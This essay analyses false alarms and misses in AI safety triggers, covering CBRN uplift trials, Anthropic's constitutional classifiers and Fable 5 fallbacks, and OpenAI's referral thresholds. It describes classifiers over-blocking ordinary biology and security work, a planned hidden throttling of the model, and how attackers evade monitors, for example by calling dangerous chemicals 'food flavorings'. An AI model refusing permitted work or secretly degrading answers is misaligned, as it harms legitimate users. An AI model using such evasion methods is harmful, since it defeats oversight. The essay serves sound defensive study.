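The interval rule has two versions. A developer that requires proof of danger raises the alarm only if the whole interval lies above 10 points, while one that requires proof of safety raises it unless the whole interval lies below 10 points.

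The table gives the error rates when the true gain is 3 points, which is too small to matter, and when it is 12 points, which is large enough to matter.

| Rule | 20 people per group: alarm at a gain of 3 | 20 per group: silence at a gain of 12 | 500 per group: alarm at a gain of 3 | 500 per group: silence at a gain of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance alone | 7% | 53% | 66% | below 0.1% |
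| Effect size alone | 13% | 38% | below 0.1% | 6% |
| Both | 7% | 53% | below 0.1% | 6% |
| Interval, proof of danger | 0.1% | 95% | below 0.1% | 65% |
| Interval, proof of safety | 80% | 1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Requiring both conditions never produces more alarms than requiring only one, so it lowers false alarms and raises misses. In the small trial, adding a significance test to the effect-size rule cuts false alarms from 13% to 7% but raises misses from 38% to 53%. In the large trial, adding the 10-point minimum to the significance rule nearly eliminates false alarms but misses 6% of the gains that matter.

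The "both" row also matches one of the two rows above it in each trial. With 20 people per group, a gain must reach 12.4 points to be significant, so the 10-point minimum has no effect. With 500 per group, 2.5 points are enough for significance, so only the 10-point minimum matters. Requiring both therefore means applying whichever condition is stricter at that sample size, and a developer that doesn't work out which one applies may not know what its trigger detects.

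In the small trial, the proof-of-safety rule fires 80% of the time at a gain too small to matter. The developer can fix that by testing more people, and with 500 per group the false alarms all but disappear. The rule therefore reverses the incentive that Raghavan and Kim describe, because a small trial makes an alarm more likely. Medical researchers use the same logic in "non-inferiority" trials, where they have to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The drawback is that developers who can't afford a large trial will often have to add safeguards their models don't need.

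Unlike a pass or fail result, an interval can also show that the data are inconclusive. For the large employer at the start of this section, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.94 to just under 1, so the disparity is probably real but too small to fail the four-fifths rule. For the small employer, the interval runs from 0.31 to 1.25. Those data fit severe discrimination against the second group about as well as a modest advantage for it, so the sensible response is to collect more.

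### A weapons trial that required both

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, required both statistical significance and a large effect in an Amazon-led trial of an unreleased model. CBRN uplift is the extra ability a model gives a non-expert to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, beyond what public tools such as a search engine provide.

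The trial had 527 participants, whom the paper also calls red teams because they played attackers. Each worked in one of the four domains and belonged to one of three groups. The first group wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another. The second only wrote a plan without the model, and the third had the model from the start. Technical and operational experts scored the plans for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which plans had involved the model. Each plan received four to six ratings.

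The researchers compared the third group with everyone who had planned without the model, to see whether it helped people plan from scratch. They also compared the two versions of the first group's plans, to see whether it helped people improve an existing plan. A domain met the rule if, on at least one measure, both comparisons showed a sufficient gain. Each gain had to be significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of tests, and had to cover at least 10% of the measure's scale.

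Only the radiological domain met it. Amazon then trained the model further not to give the kinds of help the trial had identified, and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the modified model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they repeated the test.

Requiring both comparisons makes sense because people who revised their plans had four more hours to work on them, and no group revised without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The comparison of plans written from scratch doesn't have this weakness. But the rule won't trigger for a model that helps a great deal with one task and not with the other. In the chemical domain, the operational scores of revised plans rose almost enough to count as material, but the technical scores showed no uplift. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite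 directions.

Requiring both comparisons to detect a gain also reduces statistical power. If each would detect a real gain 80% of the time and their errors were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. The comparisons share some first-day plans, so their errors partly coincide and the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

The smallest detectable gain in each domain depended on the group sizes and on how widely the scores varied. The table gives approximate figures for planning from scratch, in standard deviations of the scores. Gupta and colleagues don't state how many tests they corrected for, so the last column assumes 30.

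| Domain | Plans written with the model | Plans written without it | Gain detectable 80% of the time, no correction | Same, corrected for 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 92 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Biological | 49 | 90 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Radiological | 35 | 85 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Nuclear | 46 | 89 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The radiological domain had the smallest groups and therefore the least sensitive test, so its alarm was not due to extra data. How to interpret the lack of an alarm in the other three domains depends on how much the scores varied. If the standard deviation was 20 points on a 100-point scale, the smallest gain the test could reliably detect was about 14 points (0.7 standard deviations), well above the 10 points that the researchers had decided would matter. A true gain of exactly 10 points would then have failed the significance test about two-thirds of the time in this comparison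 alone. If the standard deviation was only 10 points, the test could reliably detect a gain of about 7 points, and the 10-point minimum was the stricter condition.

The trial is fairly good evidence against a large gain in the chemical, biological and nuclear domains, and weaker evidence against a moderate one. The same caution applies to the repeat test, because under this rule a retest with fewer participants would be less likely to set off the trigger, whatever the model could do.

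### What fifteen teams could not show

Earlier trials were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues describe one by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Expert ratings of the plans' viability did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 64% of the time. This does not mean there was a 64% chance that the models were harmless.

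A rough calculation shows that such a result can exclude little. If eight teams had a model and seven did not, the standard error of the difference would be about half a standard deviation. The trial could then have reliably detected only a gain of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, twice the minimum for the Amazon-led trial, and would have missed a true gain of half a standard deviation about 85% of the time. Whichever group did better, a p-value of 0.64 implies a 95% interval that extends to a gain of at least 0.9 standard deviations from using a model. A less even split would widen the interval.

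The trial also covered only models available in the summer of 2023, so even a precise result would provide little information about the models of 2026. A safeguard trigger that required statistical significance would not have fired, but a proof-of-safety rule almost certainly would have. The developer would then have had to choose between adding safeguards and paying for a larger trial.

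## Why are most alarms about rare behaviour false?

A classifier that monitors a chatbot scores millions of exchanges, so it doesn't have the shortage of data that a trial with 15 teams has. But almost all of those exchanges are harmless, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, while true alarms can come only from the few harmful exchanges.

Suppose a trigger monitors 10 million exchanges, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. With 90% power, it catches 90 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges. Only 90 of the roughly 5,090 alarms are true, so precision is about 1.8%.

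The general formula is Bayes' rule. If b is the base rate and f the false-alarm rate, then harmful exchanges that set off the trigger make up b × power of all traffic, and harmless ones that set it off make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the harmful part divided by the total:

precision = (b × power) / (b × power + (1 − b) × f)

The next table keeps the trigger the same and changes only the base rate.

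| Harmful exchanges | True alarms per 10 million | False alarms per 10 million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 4,950 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 4,995 | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Alarms from this trigger are more often true than false only if the base rate is above f divided by power, or about 1 in 1,800. A developer can easily overlook this in the laboratory, because the same trigger would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the exchanges are harmful.

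An alarm with 1.8% precision is still informative. It raises the chance that the exchange is harmful nearly 1,800-fold, but from only 0.001%.

Catching more of the harmful exchanges would hardly improve precision. If the trigger caught all 100, precision would rise to 2.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth instead would raise it to 15%. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 110,000.

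By comparison, when the trigger doesn't fire, it is wrong only about one time in a million. This is also mostly due to the base rate. If the developer switched the trigger off, its silence would still be correct in 99,999 of every 100,000 cases.

### The same problem in computer security

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small office network that records a million log entries a day. Axelsson groups them into 100,000 events of ten entries each and assumes that two of these events are intrusions.

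Even if the software catches both of the day's intrusions, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 adds one false alarm a day, so only two-thirds of alarms are true. If it catches 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms are true. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are true even if the software catches both intrusions. Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best came close, but the detectors in the largest evaluation caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them.

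Axelsson advised comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to catch, rather than with the number of harmless events. This comparison is also useful for AI monitors, because when the behaviour is rare, a false-alarm rate of only 0.05% can still mean 55 false alarms for every true one.

Axelsson acknowledged two weaknesses in the argument, which assumed both the base rate and the number of log entries, ten, that make up one event. The choice of unit also matters for chatbots, because a developer can count alarms by account instead of by exchange. Suppose the 10 million exchanges come from 500,000 people who each send 20, and five attackers send all 100 harmful ones. If false alarms occur at random, about 24 innocent people and practically every attacker will set off the trigger at least twice. A rule that requires two alarms on one account would have a precision of about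 17%, and a rule that requires three would have almost no false alarms.

When Anthropic announced its first constitutional classifiers in February 2025, it similarly suggested investigating users who repeatedly set them off. But the calculation is too optimistic, because false alarms aren't spread randomly across users. A chemistry teacher whose question sets off a classifier once will probably set it off again next week. And an attacker who opens a new account every few questions may never reach the limit.

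### From one judgment to two

In Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), every alarm led straight to a refusal. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked Claude's reply, and either could block the exchange. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics (the "constitution").

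Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every forbidden question. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None found a method that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version focused on chemical weapons blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers, and raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then ran a week-long public demonstration in which 339 people tried to break a guarded model, and one team succeeded with a universal jailbreak.

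The January 2026 system, Constitutional Classifiers++, checks a suspicious exchange a second time before refusing it. A probe first scores the exchange using activations that Claude has to compute anyway. If that score is high, a larger classifier scores the exchange too, without the user noticing, and the system decides whether to refuse from the weighted average of both scores. Anthropic built the larger classifier from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and it reads the question and reply together. Reading both matters because attackers had told Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the replies look innocent on their own.

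Cunningham and colleagues ran their month-long trial in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores exchanges without acting on them. For every 10 million exchanges, the probe sent 550,000 (5.5%) to the larger classifier, and about 5,000 (0.05%) would have been refused. The larger classifier therefore cleared over 99% of the exchanges that the probe flagged. If the probe alone had decided refusals, one exchange in 18 would have been refused.

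The second judgment also starts from a higher base rate. If the probe catches 95 of 100 harmful exchanges, about 1 in 5,800 escalated exchanges is harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 of all exchanges. Bayes' rule then applies again, with a base rate 17 times as high.

The design was also meant to reduce computing. In an intermediate version, a small language model screened all traffic first and escalated about 10% of it. Because that model had to read everything, it accounted for about 77% of the system's computing. With the probe in its place, the classifiers add only 3.5% as much computing as Cunningham and colleagues' rebuild of the older design did.

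Attackers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", defined as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No one got answers to all eight. The rebuilt older design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, so the new system's rate per attempt was almost three-quarters lower. This comparison is uncertain because the new system had only one case. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large in the new one's favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers had also changed the rewards and some of the questions between the two tests.

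### Is 0.05% an improvement on 0.38%?

Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. The two figures measure different things, and other comparisons give quite different results.

| System | Forbidden topics | Refusals | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | about 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic |
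| 2025 improved version | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | about 1.74% | Stated false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic |
| 2025 improved version | Chemical only | 0.38 points | Increase over Claude without classifiers |
| Later rebuild of the 2025 design | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | 0.073% | Share of production queries |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | 0.050% | Share of production queries |

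The 0.38-point increase comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents 19 extra refusals. Anthropic noted in its announcement that the increase was not statistically significant. The increase is also measured per conversation, while the 0.05% is measured per query, and a conversation with several queries has several chances of a refusal.

The fairest comparison is probably with Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuild, which covered the same kinds of weapon and used the same measure. Refusals were about a third lower under the new design, at 0.050% compared with 0.073% for the rebuild. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These systems guarded different Claude models, so differences this small may have little to do with the classifiers. The new design clearly reduced the compute needed for screening, but the evidence that it greatly reduced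 refusals is weaker.

### Turning a refusal rate into a false-alarm rate

To separate refused attackers from refused ordinary users, a developer could draw a random sample of refused exchanges and ask people with the right scientific training which ones deserved refusal. If that share is p, then

false-alarm rate = refusal rate × (1 − p) / (1 − b)

and as long as harmful exchanges are rare, 1 − b is close enough to 1 to ignore.

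Suppose the developer audits 400 of the 5,000 refusals and finds that 8 were justified. Then p is 2% and the false-alarm rate is 0.049%. Sampling error matters little here, because a true share anywhere from 1% to 4% would put the false-alarm rate between 0.048% and 0.050%. But if 240 of the 400 were justified, perhaps because attackers were unusually active that month, the false-alarm rate would be 0.02%. So the system could turn away innocent users more than twice as often in one month as in another with the same refusal rate.

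The audit should also record the topic of each request. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. If chemists and chemistry students sent 1% of the traffic but received half of the 5,000 false alarms, their false-alarm rate would be 2.5%, or 50 times the average.

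Auditing the exchanges that raised no alarm is much harder than auditing the alarms. In the example at the start of this section, the trigger let through almost 10 million exchanges, 10 of which were harmful. An auditor who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one. Reading only exchanges that the probe escalated and the larger classifier cleared would improve the odds, but it would reveal nothing about attacks that the probe missed. Developers therefore estimate power from staged attacks, but real attackers may use different methods.

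### When two stages make the same mistakes

Suppose a probe escalates 5.5% of harmless exchanges, a classifier working alone would flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and a refusal requires both to fire. If their mistakes are independent, the classifier is no more likely to flag a harmless exchange that the probe escalated than any other. The combined false alarm rate is then the product of the two rates, 0.0055%, or 550 false alarms in 10 million harmless exchanges. In the worst case, the probe escalates every harmless exchange that the classifier would flag. The combined rate is then the full 0.1%, or 10,000 false alarms, so the probe saves computing time but prevents no false refusals.

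Real systems probably lie somewhere in between. Almost any detector would flag a toxicology student's question about nerve agents. Cunningham and colleagues also trained their probe on the same kind of data as the larger classifier, with labels from another constitutional classifier, so the two may well have learned some of the same errors. The probe's scores did agree less with the larger classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. But they measured this on attempted attacks, so it is weak evidence about whether the two stages wrongly flag the same innocent questions.

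When two stages must both fire to raise an alarm, shared mistakes increase false alarms but reduce misses. Suppose each stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges. If their misses are independent, both stages fire on only about 90% of harmful exchanges. If they miss the same ones, both still fire on 95%. Ideally, the stages would disagree about harmless exchanges and agree about harmful ones, but this is difficult to arrange.

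A second stage can't recover harmful exchanges that the first screen missed, because it never receives them. If the screen catches 80 of 100 harmful exchanges, the system misses the other 20 even if the second classifier is perfect. The weighted average in Anthropic's system doesn't change this, since the system computes it only for escalated exchanges. The first threshold therefore has to be loose. In their intermediate version, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the screen flagged the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests.

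### What frequent false alarms do to the people who answer them

A human reviewer may work differently after 5,000 false alarms, while an automatic refusal does not change. Reviewers also can't directly observe the false-alarm rate, because they see only the cases that raised an alarm. From those they can learn only the precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct.

Hospitals have studied false alarms more than most workplaces have. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted 2.56 million alarms, and the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day. Specialists reviewed 12,671 alarms that had signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

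Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm valid if it correctly reported the patient's condition, and actionable if it led or should have led someone to act. On the general ward, 39% of alarms about patients' conditions were valid but only 1% were actionable. In intensive care, the figures were 76% and 13%. An AI monitor can have the same problem when it correctly detects a discussion of toxins but the user is only doing homework.

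The researchers then measured how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms. They grouped the responses by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient's monitors had produced in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
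| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These estimates come from a statistical model. In the raw data for the ward, the median response took 8.3 minutes after 80 or more such alarms and 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 58 minutes after 80 or more alarms, compared with at least 18 minutes after fewer than 30. So nurses may have answered many alarms as usual and left others for a very long time. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, and nurses also respond late when they are busy with another child. The association fits alarm fatigue but doesn't prove that false alarms caused the delay.

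In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) interrupted 138 students with alarms while they worked on a task. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest answered either all the alarms or none. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) later published these results in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

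Probability matching is a poor strategy if people can't tell which alarms are true. Someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms will answer only about a quarter of the true ones. Precision in the chatbot example was far lower than anything Bliss tested, but the same arithmetic applies. Reviewers who matched a precision of 1.8% would open about 90 of the 5,090 alarms and find one or two of the 90 flagged exchanges that were harmful. The trigger alone would still have a power of 90%, but the trigger and reviewers together would have a power below 2%.

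Air traffic controllers, by contrast, were no slower to respond to true alerts at facilities with more false ones, and no more likely to ignore them, according to *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009). The study examined 497 alerts that warned of aircraft getting too close together, 47% of which were false. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) also found only a small effect in three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, and 128 more alarms per hour added one second. But confirming an alarm may take much less effort than walking to a patient's room, so this doesn't contradict the results from the children's hospital.

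The controllers probably did well partly because they could look at the radar. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested whether being able to check an alarm changes how people respond to it. In four experiments, 256 people responded to alarms while doing other tasks. The experiments varied precision, the share of alarms that were true, from 10% to 90% by changing the base rate. When participants couldn't check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most participants ignored a significant number of them. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more effort, but an additional task changed this result.

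Reviewers can usually check an AI monitor's alarms by reading the exchanges that triggered them, so they should do better than Bliss's students if they have enough time. At five minutes each, 5,090 alarms would take about 424 hours to review, and a reviewer would find one harmful exchange every 4.7 hours.

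## What have false alarms and missed signals cost in practice?

Anthropic's two-stage system flagged 0.05% of queries in its December 2025 trial. Six months later, the company released a model with deliberately broad safeguards, which triggered in up to 5% of sessions. The two rates aren't directly comparable because a session may contain many queries, but the new safeguards also covered whole subjects that the old ones didn't.

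Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of approved organisations could use. Fable 5 had extra classifiers to flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or "distillation", the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier fired, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

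Earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, although it knew many were harmless. It worried that well-resourced attackers would use the model for dangerous research, and the model had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists use such viruses to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

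Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) adds that waiting for better ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months. That is a fair defence even from a biologist's point of view, because biologists would have had no Fable 5 for any purpose during the delay. The false alarms left them worse off only compared with a release that had a more precise classifier, which Anthropic hadn't yet built.

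### Who received the false alarms

The launch figure of under 5% is an average over all users, and the rate for one group can be far higher, as with the chemists in the earlier example. Most users would rarely see a fallback, but a biologist would see one in most work sessions.

Several complaints came from people in the affected fields. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that routine defensive work had fallen back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 (article reposted by longform.social). His examples included incident response and basic forensics. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported fallbacks in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, even on the first turn of a session.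 These reports show what kinds of harmless work set off the classifiers, but not how often.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about outside tests of the model. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because the firm counted test tasks and Anthropic counted ordinary sessions. The article also points out that the same flag had different effects depending on how people used the model. Through Anthropic's programming interface, it produced an outright refusal unless the developer had enabled the fallback. A false alarm could therefore leave one user with a slightly weaker answer and another with no answer.

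Anthropic had also planned a safeguard that would make Fable 5 less effective, without notifying the user, if a request appeared to concern the development of advanced language models. The programmer Simon Willison described a "huge outcry" over this. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback. Hidden limits raise a question of honesty, and they also make false alarms harder to count, because users can't report an error if they don't know that a trigger fired. They may blame the model for a poor answer instead.

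### A missed request closes the whole service

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how a reported miss made the model unavailable three days after its launch. Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

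Anthropic considered the miss minor because, in its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is a sensible way to find out whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. If Anthropic is right, the miss did little harm, but the response to it left all users without access for nearly three weeks.

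To get the model back into service, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this policy a "safety margin", and Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier model's.

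The announcements differ in which errors they quantify.

| 2026 | Change | Figure in the announcement | Figure not in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Most biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 4.8 | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Share of fallbacks on harmless requests |
| July 1 | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | Over 99% of attempts with one known technique blocked | Increase in false alarms |
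| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Miss rate before and after |

Anthropic gave a figure for misses in July, when it was responding to a complaint about a miss, and a figure for alarms in August, when it was responding to complaints about false alarms. Neither announcement gives figures for both errors, so readers can't tell how much of one Anthropic accepted to reduce the other.

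### Does an 85% fall in alarms show a better classifier?

For the August revision, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules for what it should block, to describe harmless uses in detail. The company asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks then fell by about 85% across its products.

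People with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or school biology stood to gain the most, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Virologists may therefore have noticed little improvement.

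A fall of this size can come from a better classifier or from a higher threshold. In the earlier hypothetical example, the classifier's scores average 40 for harmless exchanges and 60 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 29 flags 86% of harmless exchanges and misses only 0.1% of harmful ones, which resembles a policy of blocking almost all biology. Raising the threshold to about 51 cuts false alarms by 85% but raises the miss rate to 19%. To achieve the same cut without more misses, retraining would have to raise the average score of harmful exchanges from 60 to about 82.

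Anthropic probably got a much better trade-off between false alarms and missed signals than it would have by only changing the threshold. The launch classifier blocked nearly a whole subject, and a question about cholesterol looks nothing like a request to modify a virus. A classifier can learn to let such questions through without missing many dangerous requests. Requests closer to the boundary between harmless and dangerous are harder to classify. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and each new exemption gives them another kind of harmless request to imitate.

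Anthropic wrote only one thing about misses, that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful research and for research with both beneficial and dangerous uses. "Generally" could mean 99.9% of the time or 95%. If the old classifier caught 99.9% of dangerous requests and the new one catches 99%, misses have risen tenfold, even though both generally trigger.

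Anthropic could settle part of this question by running both classifiers on the same dangerous requests and publishing the results. If the new classifier caught all of 300 independent requests, its miss rate on requests of that kind would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The results might not hold for other attack methods, but they would show whether the 85% reduction came with a large increase in misses on known methods.

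Later in 2026, Anthropic reported fewer false positives for cybersecurity too. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, the technical report that accompanies the model, the updated safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic had also chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. An improved classifier could produce fewer false positives even with a wider margin. But the system card defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which may exclude harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose as a precaution. In its August post, Anthropic had called such requests false positives. A useful count would include them, because a programmer whose request goes to a weaker model loses the same amount whether or not Anthropic intended the block.

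In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was pausing general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the purpose as making sure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. A pause prevents both kinds of error in new models, since a classifier can't wrongly block or wrongly allow requests to a model the public can't use. But it also denies everyone the harmless uses, which was Anthropic's reason for rejecting this option in June.

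### An account that OpenAI banned but did not report

In February 2026, a person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed that person's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. In June 2025, an automated system had detected the account, and the company had sent it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to inform the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but didn't refer it to the police, because it didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for a referral required.

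The automated detector therefore worked, but the second trigger, the referral rule, did not fire. A more sensitive detector would not have changed this, because the account had already reached people who could have referred it. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. This could help with accounts that the detector misses, but looser thresholds would give reviewers more harmless accounts to read and perhaps less time for each.

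OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who open new accounts also failed to catch this user's second account. The company discovered the account only after the perpetrator's name became public, and then gave the information to the police. This failure matters because a ban ends OpenAI's view of what a person is doing on the banned account, and if the user returns unnoticed, reviewers will assess the new account without knowing about the old one.

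Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the killings. The police might have found grounds to act, or made enquiries and closed the case. Families of victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in deaths or injuries, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

### How the referral criteria changed

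Under OpenAI's earlier public standard, reviewers might refer a case to the police if they found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (TechNadu, *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*). O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone may be close to violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

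OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the full process. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. OpenAI investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, using structured criteria, and notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk". So the risk must still be imminent, but reviewers need less explicit evidence of it.

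O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI had apparently begun to revise its criteria before the killings. O'Leary doesn't mention whether the company reviewed the accounts it had already banned under the old criteria. A developer that loosens a threshold can apply the new one to its stored cases, or at least to the most recent and most serious. This takes reviewers' time, and many old cases will be out of date, but without it the new threshold protects people only from users whom the system happens to flag again.

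### What one missed case can and cannot show

The Tumbler Ridge case is a good reason to re-examine the old criteria, because it shows that they could miss a future killer whose account reviewers had already examined. But the case alone can't show where the new threshold should be, since that also depends on how many other accounts looked similar.

Suppose OpenAI banned 20 accounts in 2025 on comparable evidence, and one of the users later killed someone. Referring all 20 would have brought 19 other people to the attention of the police, which many would accept for a chance to prevent a killing. If there were 20,000 such accounts, the police would have received 19,999 other names and could hardly have investigated each one thoroughly. Both situations include the same single known miss, and O'Leary's letter doesn't give the number of similar accounts, so it can't show which situation is closer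 to the truth.

ChatGPT has so many users that even rare signs of danger involve many people. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that it had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published figures on users' mental health. If 1 in 100,000 of them showed a warning sign in one week, that would be more than 8,000 people. Most would probably never hurt anyone, and some would be writing fiction or venting anger.

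OpenAI's assurance that it would refer the account today is also weak evidence about the new criteria, because anyone who reads the record now knows what the user later did, and details that seemed ambiguous in June 2025 will look much clearer. A fairer test would mix the record with those of other banned users, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and give them all to reviewers who don't recognise the case. The number of other accounts they chose to refer would be as informative as their decision on this one.

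### More than 200 referrals

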